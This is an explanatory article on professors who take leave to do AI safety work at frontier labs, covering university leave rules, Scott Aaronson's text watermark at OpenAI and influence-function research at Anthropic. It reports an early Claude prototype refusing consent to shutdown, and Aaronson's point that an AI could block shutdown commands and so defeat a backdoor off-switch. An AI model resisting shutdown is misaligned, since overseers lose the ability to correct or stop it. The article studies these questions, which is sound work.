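# University researchers who take leave to work on AI safety at AI companies

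## How a professor takes leave to work at an AI company

Since 2022, some university researchers, most of them computer scientists, have taken leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies are frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models. AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems. It ranges from practical work, such as keeping a chatbot from helping someone build a weapon, to work closer to basic science, such as finding out why a model cheats on a task. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a model do what people intend.

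Many of these researchers had tenure, a permanent post from which a university can dismiss a professor only for serious cause. Stanford University's *Appointments, Reappointments and Promotions in the Professoriate* (2026) defines it as "security of appointment which continues to the date of academic retirement". Few people want to give that up for a job that may last a year or two, and universities have long had rules that let professors take leave and return. But they wrote those rules mostly for scholarship, and a salaried job at a company doesn't fit them well.

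### What the lab has and what the professor brings

A university group can study a released model by sending it prompts and reading the answers, as any customer can. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the group can also look inside the model and retrain it. Neither method gives the group access to models the company has trained but not released, or to the partly trained versions it saved along the way. Some safety research requires that access. For example, researchers need the saved versions to find out which stage of training produced an unwanted behavior, because they have to compare the model before and after that stage. They also need access to a model before its release if they want to test a safeguard before the public uses it.

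Companies also have more compute, the processing power needed to train and test AI models. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021, when the average industry model was 29 times the size of the average academic one. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counts "notable" models, which need not be large. Companies produced nearly 90 percent of those that appeared in 2024, up from 60 percent the year before. By either measure, universities build few of the models that safety researchers most want to study. Money for chips would close only part of the gap, because companies also employ engineers who keep very large training runs going and build the tools for examining the results. In university groups, that work often falls to doctoral students, who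 leave when they graduate.

The benefits to the lab are harder to measure. In the same index, universities were still ahead as a source of the most highly cited research, and a senior professor has usually spent decades choosing problems and telling real results from accidents of the experiment. Some also bring expertise from a neighbouring field. Cryptographers, for instance, are used to assuming that an adversary will look for the one case the designer forgot. A respected professor's name also helps a company that wants regulators and recruits to believe it takes safety seriously. Professors who can return to a university post can perhaps disagree with the company more openly than other employees can, though company pay, often well above a university's, gives them a reason not to.

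### Four arrangements

A professor who wants to work at an AI company can take a sabbatical or unpaid leave, hold a dual appointment, or resign. Universities grant sabbaticals after years of service, usually with full or partial pay. A professor on unpaid leave receives no university salary but may return to the same post afterward. In a dual appointment, the professor works for a university and a company at the same time.

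| Arrangement | Who pays | Who directs the work | Duties left at the university | The university post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabbatical | The university, in full or in part | The professor, under a plan that the university approved | No teaching or committees; often doctoral students | Kept, with a duty to return |
| Unpaid leave | The company | The company | Arrangements for students; disclosure of outside interests | Kept, usually for a year or two |
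| Dual appointment | Both, each for its share | Each employer, for its share | Teaching, students and service, in proportion | Kept, often part-time |
| Resignation | The company | The company | None | Lost |

A secondment is a fixed-term placement with another organisation, after which the first employer expects the person back. It is closely related to unpaid leave. The University of Chicago's *Academic Leaves* describes a version for government agencies, normally under a written agreement with the agency. The university has a different arrangement for companies, described below.

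### Why a sabbatical rarely covers a company salary

Professors earn sabbaticals through years of service. Under the University of California's *Leaves of Absence/Sabbatical Leaves* (2022), a professor on the quarter calendar earns one credit for each quarter of service, or three a year. An academic year away takes 18 credits (six years) at 67 percent of salary, or 27 credits (nine years) at full salary, and one year is the most a professor can take at full pay. UC Santa Barbara's *Sabbatical Leave* (2026) lists the same rate of nine credits for a quarter at full salary, so the scale was still in force this spring. Professors at Stanford's medical school earn 30 days of sabbatical for each year of service, up to 360 days, according to Stanford Medicine's *Faculty Leaves*. At Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS), only tenured professors get what the faculty calls a sabbatical, ordinarily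 after six semesters of teaching in residence, according to Harvard FAS's *Chapter 3C*.

The obstacle to spending a sabbatical at a company is a limit on outside pay. The University of California's policy says that "sabbatical leave shall not be used as a means of augmenting personal income" and forbids gainful employment during the leave, with two main exceptions. First, professors may still do the ordinary amount of outside professional work, which UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Academic Personnel Manual* puts at 39 days for a professor on an academic-year contract, even if the sabbatical is on partial pay. Second, a professor on partial pay may draw extra salary for approved research, up to the level of the regular salary. That money normally has to come from a university or a national laboratory, but a campus's chancellor may allow "other research institutions". The chancellor would presumably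 decide whether an AI company qualifies.

Stanford University's *Consulting and Other Outside Professional Activities by Members of the Academic Council* lets a professor on a part-paid sabbatical make up the missing salary from outside sources and also consult for up to 13 days a quarter. Even during a sabbatical, the professor may not take a line-management role or a title that implies one, and so could advise an AI company's safety team but not run it.

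Harvard's schools have different rules. The school of public health will not grant a sabbatical for "regular academic or other employment of financial advantage elsewhere" (Harvard Chan School, 2024). Harvard Medical School evidently expects some professors to spend their sabbaticals in the for-profit sector, and in *Sabbatical Leaves* it asks them to consult the research integrity office about conflicts first. So if a professor announces "a sabbatical at OpenAI", readers can't tell from the word "sabbatical" who was paying the professor or how many days a week they could work for the company. People also use "sabbatical" for a year of unpaid leave, which a professor would normally have to take to earn a full-time company salary under rules like California's.

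### Unpaid leave

During unpaid leave, the company can set the professor's pay and direct the work. The University of California's *Leaves of Absence/Other Leaves Without Pay* (2025) counts "innovation and entrepreneurship activities" among the good causes for such leave, provided that the time away will make the professor more useful to the university afterwards. Each leave lasts at most a year. The university may renew it for up to a year at a time, "but not indefinitely", and normally grants more than one year only to professors with tenure or its equivalent. Before approving a leave, the university must consider how the absence will affect the department's teaching, research and service.

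The University of Chicago offers "entrepreneurial leave," which allows a professor to work full-time for a start-up or an established company, normally for one year. An extension requires the same approvals again, and the first year must have been satisfactory for the university as well. The professor does no teaching or committee work during the leave, but must make "suitable arrangements" for doctoral students with the dean or chair, which may mean that someone else advises them. On an ordinary research leave, a Chicago professor continues to advise doctoral students as usual. Under Harvard FAS's *Chapter 3E*, untenured professors on the tenure track keep advising and mentoring students during research leave, whether paid or unpaid.

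A professor on unpaid leave is still a university employee and remains subject to two sets of university rules. Conflict of interest rules cover financial or personal stakes that could bias a researcher's judgment, such as owning shares in an AI company while publishing on its models. Conflict of commitment rules cover outside work that takes time or loyalty owed to the university. Stanford University and the University of California lift their time limits on outside work during unpaid leave but still require disclosure. UC Santa Cruz also requires professors on unpaid leave to seek prior approval for the kinds of outside work most likely to cause a conflict, and to report their outside activities every year. Those annual reports are open to public inspection, unlike the company's side of the arrangement.

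Harvard's *Guidelines for Managing Faculty Research Portfolio During Leave of Absence* (2024) call for a review of a professor's research portfolio before any leave of more than about three months, whatever its purpose. Leave can also complicate the handling of inventions. A professor on unpaid leave from the University of California remains subject to its intellectual property rules while signing a contract with a company that will have its own.

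An untenured professor also has to consider the tenure clock, the fixed number of years a university allows for winning tenure. At Stanford University, unpaid leave pauses the usual seven-year clock but not a second limit of ten years, and a sabbatical pauses neither. At Harvard's school of public health, the clock keeps running through any leave taken for professional reasons, according to Harvard Chan School (2023). A year at a lab without publishable work would set back a junior researcher there much more than a tenured one.

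### Two jobs, or resignation

Consulting is the most limited way for a professor to work for both a university and a company. Stanford allows 13 days of consulting in a 13-week quarter, or one day a week. The University of California's limit of 39 days per academic year and Harvard's limit of 20 percent of professional effort are roughly the same. That is enough time to comment on other people's experiments, but probably too little to run one's own.

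Going part-time at the university changes the sum. Stanford University sets the number of consulting days in a quarter by a formula, where F is the fraction of a full-time post that the professor still holds:

13 × F + 6 × 13 × (1 − F)

A part-time professor's allowance for outside work is the usual one day a week multiplied by the university share of the job, plus six days a week multiplied by the remaining share. A professor on a 75 percent appointment gets 29¼ days a quarter. One on a half-time appointment gets 45½, or three and a half days a week, and can then spend more of the week working for the company than for the university. In 2018, AI researchers publicly debated whether such dual appointments were good for universities.

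Both universities are strictest about involving students in a professor's outside work. At UC Santa Cruz, a professor needs the dean's approval before involving any student they teach, grade or supervise. Stanford bars its students and staff from such work altogether, through an addendum that professors must give to any outside employer before signing a contract. Since February 2025, the company has had to sign the addendum or acknowledge it in writing. Under the addendum, the professor's first responsibility is to Stanford, and the company may not limit the publication of work done at Stanford or on its behalf, or get early or exclusive access to Stanford's research results. The company's own contract governs what can be published from the professor's work for the company.

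Resigning is simpler than taking leave. A professor who resigns has no further obligations to the university, unless a recent sabbatical requires a period of service afterward. The professor also has no claim to the old post, so returning later requires a new appointment. Smaller entitlements are lost too. For example, a professor who leaves the University of California and is later rehired does not get the old sabbatical credit back.

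### A sabbatical year followed by an unpaid year

Suppose a tenured professor joined a University of California campus on the quarter calendar in fall 2020 and earns $180,000 for the academic year. By June 2026 she has 18 credits toward a sabbatical. She has applied to take one in 2026–27, and her application describes the project, where she will do it, whom she will work with and the money she expects to receive. The University of California treats a sabbatical as a privilege, so the campus can refuse or postpone it if her absence would disrupt teaching.

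From late September 2026 to June 2027, the university pays her 67 percent of her salary, or $120,600. She can spend the year on her own project as a guest of the lab, but the lab can employ her for only 39 days of it. If the chancellor accepts the lab as a research institution, the lab may also pay her up to $59,400 for approved research, bringing her up to her normal salary. UCLA's *Synopsis of Academic Personnel Manual Section 740* exempts the months between the spring and fall terms from the ban on outside employment, and the 39-day limit does not apply then either, as long as she draws no summer salary from the university.

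During the sabbatical, she asks for a second year of leave, 2027–28, without pay. Ordinarily she would have to return right after the sabbatical and serve for at least as long as she had been away. The chancellor may let her postpone her return to take unpaid leave no longer than the sabbatical. If the chancellor agrees, she can join the lab as a full-time employee in mid-June 2027 and stay until the fall term of 2028, about fifteen months, with the lab paying her whole salary.

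She has to return to the university in the fall of 2028 and work there until June 2029. Within 90 days of returning, she must submit a report on what the sabbatical achieved, which goes into the file for her next promotion or raise. If she resigns without returning, she must repay the full $120,600. If she leaves after one of the three quarters, she owes two thirds of it, $80,400. Only the chancellor can waive the debt. She also earned no sabbatical credit in either year away, so her next academic year at 67 percent pay cannot begin before the fall of 2034.

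A professor who has spent a sabbatical year and then a year of unpaid leave at a lab will have trouble staying for a third. The rules on unpaid leave would allow another renewal, but the sabbatical rules let her postpone her return only once, by at most a year. If she stays longer, she has to refund the salary the university paid her during the sabbatical. She would have no salary to refund if she had taken unpaid leave from the start, so a professor who suspects she may not come back is better off not using the sabbatical, if the lab will pay her from the first day.

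Elsewhere, professors usually cannot take a third consecutive year of leave. Stanford Medicine's *Leave Policies* quotes university-wide limits of two consecutive academic years away and, normally, six quarters of leave in any seven years. A sabbatical year and an unpaid year use up all six quarters, so a Stanford professor who was away from 2026 to 2028 could not normally take another full year until 2033–34. If she did not return after the sabbatical, the medical school would bill her department. Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs describes the same two-year maximum, with extensions rare except for illness or military service.

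Harvard is the strictest of the group. Harvard FAS's *Chapter 3A* prohibits more than two successive years of leave of any kind, and allows a second unpaid year only occasionally, for service in the public interest. A professor who wanted two unpaid years at a lab would have to argue that safety work inside a private company is a public service. After two years, the professor must return or resign. At the Harvard Chan School, the appointment of a professor who hasn't returned ends the day the leave does.

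## Scott Aaronson at OpenAI, 2022 to 2024

Scott Aaronson went on leave from the University of Texas at Austin in June 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He planned to stay one year but stayed two. Aaronson works on computational complexity, the theory of how much time and memory a computation needs, and had spent most of his career studying what quantum computers can and can't do. He had studied AI for a year or two in graduate school, around 2000, before dropping it for quantum computing. In an interview published in April 2023, he told Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he was "very skeptical" when OpenAI approached him, because plenty of people knew more about AI than he did.

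### An offer by way of a blog

Several readers of Aaronson's blog had asked him in the comments what it would take for him to work on alignment. Aaronson recounted his reply in *OpenAI!*, the post announcing his leave. He told them that money wasn't the main thing, and said he would need a technical question, "even just a small one", that he had some chance of answering and an unusual angle on. He explained that he had a terrible track record of working on topics just because he felt he should. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, read the exchange and wrote to ask if he was serious.

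Aaronson had classes to teach and suggested joining in a later year. People at OpenAI told him that this would be the big year for AI, according to The Texas Orator's *An Interview with Dr. Scott Aaronson*, from late 2023. They also let him work from Austin, where his family and students were, and fly to San Francisco once a month. He kept 30 percent of his time for UT Austin, where he continued to run the Quantum Information Center and advise students and postdocs. He gave up teaching, and he told one disappointed reader that his main hesitation was about the students who had counted on taking his quantum course.

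Aaronson called his time at OpenAI a leave, but he still gave 30 percent of his time to the university, so it was close to a dual appointment. In the comments on his May 2024 post *Openness on OpenAI*, he described himself as a "temporary contractor" without equity in the company. His pay is not public, and neither is who paid for his university time.

OpenAI had a particular reason to want a complexity theorist. Complexity theorists have long studied interactive proofs, in which a weak but honest verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying. The verifier chooses some of the questions at random, so a prover who lies once has to keep giving answers that fit the lie, and will almost certainly be caught. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a verifier with modest computing power can use this method to check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of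 memory, even one that might take the computer longer than the age of the universe. The OpenAI team hoped for something similar with a human as the verifier and a superhuman AI as the prover. Paul Christiano, once Aaronson's student at MIT, had done much to bring such ideas into AI safety and had helped start OpenAI's safety group.

Since about 2005, Aaronson had known people who worried about AI catastrophe, but he had kept his distance from them. He objected that a science needs either experiments or a mathematical theory so that researchers can find their mistakes, and he thought alignment had neither. He changed his mind because of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, since researchers could now test safety ideas on a real system.

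Some people on social media suspected that OpenAI wanted Aaronson more for his reputation than for his research. He answered that he couldn't prove otherwise, and that "whatever work I do on the topic will have to speak for itself."

### The search for a project

Aaronson wanted a project that OpenAI could use in a real product, that addressed a real danger, and that theoretical computer science could contribute to. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk he gave in November 2022, he admitted he had feared that no project would meet all three conditions. His bosses had larger ambitions. In weekly calls, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, would praise his concrete projects and then ask for the mathematical definition of goodness, or a formal account of what it means for an AI to love humanity, and Aaronson said he would keep thinking about it.

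One of Aaronson's ideas was a cryptographic off-switch, a backdoor planted on purpose so that people could shut down an AI that had learned to disable ordinary off-switches. Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and two other computer scientists had shown how to plant a backdoor in some simple neural networks, using a secret input that makes the network produce whatever output the planter chose. Finding the backdoor is as hard as breaking certain codes, even for someone who can read every weight. Some people took this result as bad news for safety. Aaronson also thought about how a system can learn in situations where a wrong guess is fatal, which he called "Minesweeper learning" after the computer game.

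The idea for his main project came partly from his blog, where trolls had been impersonating his colleagues in the comments. He realized how easy a language model would make this. Students could also pass off its essays as their own, and governments could use it to flood websites with propaganda. Nearly every misuse he could think of depended on hiding the model's involvement, so a reliable way to recognize its text would help against all of these.

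Aaronson chose to make machine-written text detectable by adding a hidden signal, or watermark, as the model generates it. OpenAI could instead have stored everything its models wrote and let people search the archive, but searches might reveal what other customers had been writing. It could also have trained a second model to tell human prose from machine prose, but early detectors of that kind sometimes mistook Shakespeare or the Bible for machine output, and the task gets harder as models write more like people.

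### How the watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the company's server ordinarily draws one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson kept the probabilities but replaced the random draw.

His method uses a secret key and a pseudorandom function, a formula whose results look random to anyone without the key. For each candidate token i, the function takes the candidate together with the four tokens before it and returns a number r_i between 0 and 1. If p_i is the probability that the model gave the token, the server picks the token with the largest value of

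r_i^(1/p_i)

Because r_i is less than 1, raising it to a high power makes it smaller. A token with a probability of 1 percent has its number raised to the 100th power, so it can win only if that number is very close to 1. Suppose the model has written "The soup was still" and is considering two tokens:

| Next token | Probability p | Pseudorandom number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
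| warm | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

The server picks "warm", although the model gave "hot" a higher probability. If the preceding words had been different, the function would have returned different numbers, and the server would usually have picked "hot".

"Hot" wins exactly 70 percent of the time. To anyone without the key, the two numbers look like independent random draws, spread evenly between 0 and 1. "Warm" wins when its number is greater than the number for "hot" raised to the power 3/7. If "hot" has 0.5, for example, "warm" needs more than 0.74. This threshold averages 0.7 over all possible values for "hot", so "warm" exceeds it 30 percent of the time.

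A little calculus proves the same for any number of tokens. The value r_j^(1/p_j) is below some number x exactly when r_j is below x^(p_j), which happens with probability x^(p_j). The value for token i therefore falls at x with probability density p_i · x^(p_i − 1). All the other values are below x with probability x^(1 − p_i), because the other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p_i. The chance density for token i winning with the value x is the product:

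p_i · x^(p_i − 1) · x^(1 − p_i) = p_i

The powers of x cancel, and adding up over all x from 0 to 1 gives p_i, the probability the model originally assigned. Fu showed in *Theory Proofs for Aaronson's LLM Water Mark Method* (2024) that the rule is a form of the Gumbel-max trick, an older method of random sampling.

This surprised people at OpenAI, who expected a watermark to make the writing worse. But the guarantee covers only one token choice at a time. Whenever the same four tokens recur, the scheme uses the same pseudorandom numbers, so across many outputs the model will favor some phrases. Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reported that for some prompts a reader could plainly notice the bias. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir later designed a scheme whose output nobody can distinguish from unmarked text without breaking the cryptography.

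### Detection, and why predictable text escapes it

The detector needs the text and the key. It doesn't need the prompt or the model's probabilities, which a teacher holding a suspicious essay wouldn't have. For each token in the text it recomputes r and adds

ln(1/(1 − r))

to a running total. In the soup example, "warm" had r = 0.9 and adds about 2.3. In text without the watermark, r is as likely to be low as high, and the average works out to exactly 1 per token. A 200-token passage would score about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. Marked text scores higher because the rule favors tokens with a high r.

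The increase depends on how many good options the model had. If it was choosing among k equally likely tokens, the chosen one adds an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/k, which is 1.5 for two options and about 2.9 for ten. For the choice between "hot" and "warm", the average is about 1.45. If only one token is possible, the server picks it whatever its r, so the average is 1, the same as in unmarked text.

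If all 200 tokens involved a choice like the one about the soup, the text would score about 290, more than six standard deviations above the average for ordinary text. If only 20 of the 200 did, the expected score would be 209, which ordinary text often reaches. A list of the first 200 prime numbers can carry almost no watermark, and the same is true of the word after "The ball rolls down the", since the model gives "hill" a probability of more than 99 percent.

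Aaronson proved how long a text the detector needs. The number of tokens grows in proportion to

(1/δ²) · log(1/α)

where δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how uncertain the model was about what came next, and α is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer. Text that is half as unpredictable has to be four times as long. Greater confidence costs less: going from one error in a hundred to one in ten thousand only doubles the length. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype, and a few hundred tokens were usually enough for a reasonable signal.

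The watermark survives light editing, because a changed word affects only the five-token windows that contain it. Shorter windows would let it survive more editing but make the favored phrases easier to notice. Aaronson had no defense against a student who asked for an essay in French and ran it through a translation program, or who had another model paraphrase it. He also noted that if everyone could use the detector, a cheater could keep changing words until the text passed. Publishing the key would be worse, because anyone could write something vile and watermark it as OpenAI's.

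### A second year, and a tool on the shelf

The leave was supposed to end in the summer of 2023. Aaronson has given no formal reason for extending it. In the Texas Orator interview that November, he said only that he had enjoyed the job and was in his second year. He had a reason to stay, since OpenAI had a working prototype of the watermark but had not put it in ChatGPT.

By then the obstacles were mostly not technical. Customers might resent the watermark and switch to a competitor that didn't use one. OpenAI would have to decide who could use the detector. It might also be unfair to watermark everything written by the millions of people who use a chatbot to write more fluently in English, their second language.

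OpenAI's leadership eventually decided against watermarking text, mostly because of the risk to the product, Aaronson wrote in his August 2026 post *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*. A company could lose customers if it watermarked its text and its competitors didn't. A law requiring all of them to do it would have removed that worry. Aaronson hoped California would pass one, but the state required watermarks only for audio and visual content.

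### The end of the Superalignment team

During his second year, Aaronson was on the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, which OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. That November, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever's support, but Altman returned within days. Sutskever left the company in May 2024, as Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism. Leike resigned the same week and publicly accused OpenAI of putting products ahead of safety. The company split up the team and moved its members to other groups.

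Both of the people who recruited Aaronson had left OpenAI. His leave was due to end that summer anyway, and he decided to spend the remaining months on safety work, including trying to get the watermark into use. The board's failure to remove Altman had already convinced him that it would take more than safety researchers' bad feelings to slow AI development. He thought it would take dramatic evidence, so he put more weight on experiments that test models for dangerous abilities.

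Aaronson defended the people he had worked with. He said that in two years he had never found "a smoke-filled room" where insiders laughed at those who took safety seriously, though he admitted that he had mostly met people who cared about it. In the comments, one reader pointed out that nobody would have let him into such a room. Another said that tech companies often keep a "science project" going to placate prestigious staff, and suggested that Aaronson might have been OpenAI's. He was well placed to judge his colleagues' sincerity, but that doesn't show how much they could influence the company. OpenAI had not put the one tool he built for it into use by the time he left.

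He could say all this in public because, as far as he knew, he had signed only a confidentiality agreement when he joined OpenAI, and nothing that barred him from criticizing the company.

### Text watermarks in 2026

Google was the first large company to put a text watermark into general use. Its SynthID system marks text from its Gemini models using a method Aaronson calls extremely similar to his own. He has complained that Google lets few people use the detector.

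The others followed when the EU's AI Act began requiring companies, on August 2, 2026, to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced a version of SynthID for new Claude models worldwide and traced this family of methods to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. When Google tested SynthID on live Gemini traffic, users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. Anthropic says code usually carries less of a watermark than prose, because much of the code has to be exact. Aaronson is more hopeful about watermarking code, since programmers can choose variable names and write the same step in several ways.

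OpenAI came last, announcing a text watermark called textGrain in October 2026, more than two years after Aaronson left. According to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), the company planned to add it to text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the European Union within weeks, and to let software developers anywhere switch it on. The detector was set to flag 1 percent of unmarked texts by mistake. In OpenAI's tests on psychology texts, it caught about 80 percent of 200-token passages and 95 percent of 400-token ones. It did much worse on mathematics, where the wording is less flexible.

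Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17 percent. A similar drop would not be surprising in a scheme like Aaronson's, because random changes to that many words leave only about 24 percent of the five-word windows intact. The detector would then need a text roughly 18 times as long to reach the same confidence. Aaronson was right in 2022 that the signal survives a few changed words, but a determined student can alter the text much more extensively.

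The professors who have been begging Aaronson for a way to catch cheating still can't make much use of these tools. OpenAI gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organizations. In August, Aaronson understood that anyone would be able to check text for Claude's watermark, but Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the company has limited access so far and takes requests from others. A positive result wouldn't prove cheating anyway, because Claude's mark can also appear in a student's own essay if Claude translated it. For now Aaronson mostly sends his colleagues to Pangram, a commercial detector that looks for patterns typical of AI writing and needs no watermark.

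### A theory group in Austin

Aaronson returned to UT Austin after the leave and kept working on AI safety. He has a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to build a group that applies theoretical computer science to alignment. In late 2025 he was recruiting doctoral students, as well as postdocs to start in fall 2026, and inviting alignment researchers to bring the group their problems. He explained this in *Theory and AI Alignment*, which is based on a talk he gave that October at a workshop of the UK's AI Security Institute.

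One of those problems came from Christiano. In a neural network with 2n input bits, n outputs and random weights, a given input makes all the outputs negative with a probability of about 1 in 2^n, so about 2^n of the 2^(2n) possible inputs should do it. If no input did, that would be an astonishing coincidence, and Christiano conjectured that there must be a reason for it that is short enough to write down and check. If he is right, there is more hope of proving, without trying every input, that a network will never do some dangerous thing.

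Aaronson doubts it, and suspects that such a network would usually have the property for reasons nobody could untangle. He and John Dunbar, an undergraduate at UT Austin, have not settled the question, but they worked out which kinds of random network it makes sense to ask it about. In some kinds, the output hardly depends on the input. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that, in networks far wider than they are deep, different inputs give unrelated outputs only if the function that each artificial neuron applies averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU, one of the most common of these functions, meets this condition only after a suitable constant is subtracted from it.

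Other researchers have found technical problems in the work on hidden backdoors that inspired the off-switch. Aaronson now points out that even an undetectable backdoor might not be hard to remove, because an AI could wrap itself in a program that blocks anything resembling a shutdown command. He wants a definition of a backdoor that a model could remove only by damaging its own abilities.

Aaronson says that theory has offered little to alignment so far. Nearly all the progress has come from trying things out, and he worries that methods found that way will fail against an AI smarter than the people testing it. On what theory could do about that, he said after more than three years, "I still don't feel like I have any systematic answer to that question." He had a collection of separate problems where he thought a theorist's view had helped or might help. The interactive proofs that first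 interested OpenAI remain a hope, but those theorems apply only to statements that someone has put into mathematical form. Nobody knows how to do that for "this AI will be nice", which he suggested might be 90% of the problem.

Aaronson considers the watermark probably his best-known contribution to AI safety. It's hard to say how much its success depends on his leave, because groups at Maryland, Stanford and Berkeley came up with similar ideas independently, and the EU got Anthropic and OpenAI to act. He never published a paper on it, though writing papers was one of his goals for the year. By the time he started writing one, the field had absorbed the method and moved on, and he says he "shirked" his duty. But he doesn't regret taking the job. When the Superalignment team broke up, he wrote that his mistake had been to spend 15 years avoiding the subject.

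## David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse at Anthropic

David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse, two computer scientists at the University of Toronto, were working at Anthropic by the summer of 2023. Duvenaud stayed for about sixteen months and then returned to the university. Grosse still works at both Anthropic and the university.

Duvenaud told Filan in *David Duvenaud on Sabotage Evaluations and the Post-AGI Future*, an interview from the week his leave ended, that he and Grosse had decided around 2017 to try to contribute to AI safety, and that both had taken on doctoral students. He said he had been a mainstream academic with an interest in the subject until he went to Anthropic, and that safety researchers had hoped he would join them and "lend legitimacy". Grosse, while still an assistant professor, told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, that people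 would probably build machines smarter than themselves within a few decades. He thought the only hope for a good outcome was to prepare well in advance.

| | Duvenaud | Grosse |
|---|---|---|
| Dates at Anthropic | June 2023 to October 2024 | From August 2023 at the latest; still there in August 2026 |
| Arrangement | "Extended sabbatical" | Visiting researcher at first, later a dual appointment |
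| Who paid | Not public | Not public |
| Role | Head of the Alignment Evaluations team | Researcher on the Alignment Science team |
| University post | Kept, and returned to | Kept throughout |

According to his résumé, Duvenaud led a team of five that built evaluations to meet commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing more dangerous models. The month he joined, he stopped advising Cohere, a Canadian company that trains language models, and the investment firm Radical Ventures. He kept his role in a drug-design company he cofounded. The description of his leave as "extended" suggests that an ordinary sabbatical did not cover the whole period, but the terms are not public.

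Even less is public about Grosse's arrangement. He called himself a visiting researcher in a talk in December 2023. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists him among the foundation's 2024 senior fellows, as both a Toronto professor and a member of Anthropic's technical staff. How he divides his time between the two is not public.

### Tracing an answer back to the training data

Researchers at Anthropic told an early prototype of Claude, the company's chatbot, that an experiment was over and that they needed its consent to shut it down. The model refused and wrote that it enjoyed living. Nobody can tell from the answer whether the model was repeating a scene from science fiction or drawing on a general notion of survival it had picked up from many unrelated texts.

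One way to find out would be to remove a text from the training data, train the model again and see if the answer changes. That would cost millions of dollars for each text. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated the effect without retraining. They used a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s to find out whether a few data points were distorting their results. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example had slightly more weight:

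influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, z is the training example, and f is the quantity to explain, such as the log probability of Claude's refusal. L(z, θ) is the loss on the example, which measures how badly the model predicts it. ∇ marks a gradient, a list of how much a quantity changes when each parameter increases slightly. The gradient on the right describes how the example pushes on the parameters, and the one on the left describes how changes to the parameters affect f.

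H, the Hessian, connects the two. It describes the curvature of the loss over the whole training set, or how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. In directions where the curvature is high, one more example hardly moves the parameters, because moving them would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data. Multiplying the example's gradient by the inverse of H converts it into a change in the parameters. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

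Suppose a model predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance by its only parameter, a price per kilometer. Its training data are three trips: 1 km for $1, 1 km for $3, and 2 km for $4. If the loss is half the squared error, the best price is $2 per kilometer, and the model predicts $10 for a 5 km trip. Now someone wants to know how that prediction would change if the data included a fourth trip of 1 km for $6.

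The prediction for 5 km rises by 5 for every unit of θ, so the first gradient is 5. The gradient of the loss on the new trip is the distance times the error, 1 × (2 − 6) = −4. The Hessian is the average squared distance in the training data, (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. The influence is

−5 × (1/2) × (−4) = 10

This is a rate of change per unit of weight. Each of the three original trips has a weight of 1/3, so adding the fourth at the same weight should raise the prediction by about $3.33. Retraining on all four trips raises it by $2.86. The estimate is too high because it assumes the prediction keeps rising at its initial rate. With 300 trips in the same proportions, one extra trip changes the prediction much less, and the estimate and the actual change are both about 3.3 cents.

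### Inverting a matrix that nobody can store

The taxi model's Hessian is a single number, but the Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters has 52 billion rows and 52 billion columns, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. No computer could store it, let alone invert it. Earlier researchers had avoided writing the matrix out by approaching the answer in steps, but this often took thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. The largest models they had handled were image models with 300 million parameters.

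The exact Hessian also posed a theoretical problem because it may not have an inverse. Companies usually stop training a network before the loss reaches its minimum, and many different settings of the parameters may fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues replaced it with a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, and added a small constant along the diagonal, which guarantees an inverse. Their method therefore answers a narrower question, which is how the model would change if it learned a given text slightly better while keeping its other outputs and its parameters close to where they are.

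To invert the new matrix, they used a shortcut that Grosse and James Martens had published in 2015 for speeding up training. It treats each layer separately and approximates the layer's part of the matrix as a product of two much smaller matrices, one describing the signals entering the layer and the other describing the gradients at its output. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its part of the full matrix has a trillion entries, but the two small matrices have only a million each. Inverting the two small matrices gives the inverse of their product. The study's version, EK-FAC, also corrects the amount of curvature in each main direction. In tests on smaller models, it was about as accurate as the step-by-step method and orders of magnitude faster.

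The remaining problem was computing gradients for the whole training corpus, which would have taken as much computation as training the model again, and would have had to be repeated for every question. Their first idea was to search only texts that shared words with the question, but this missed the most interesting cases, where the connection was abstract. They ended up searching about 10 million unfiltered sequences and sharing the gradient computations among roughly 50 questions at a time, as Grosse (2023) explained in *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*.

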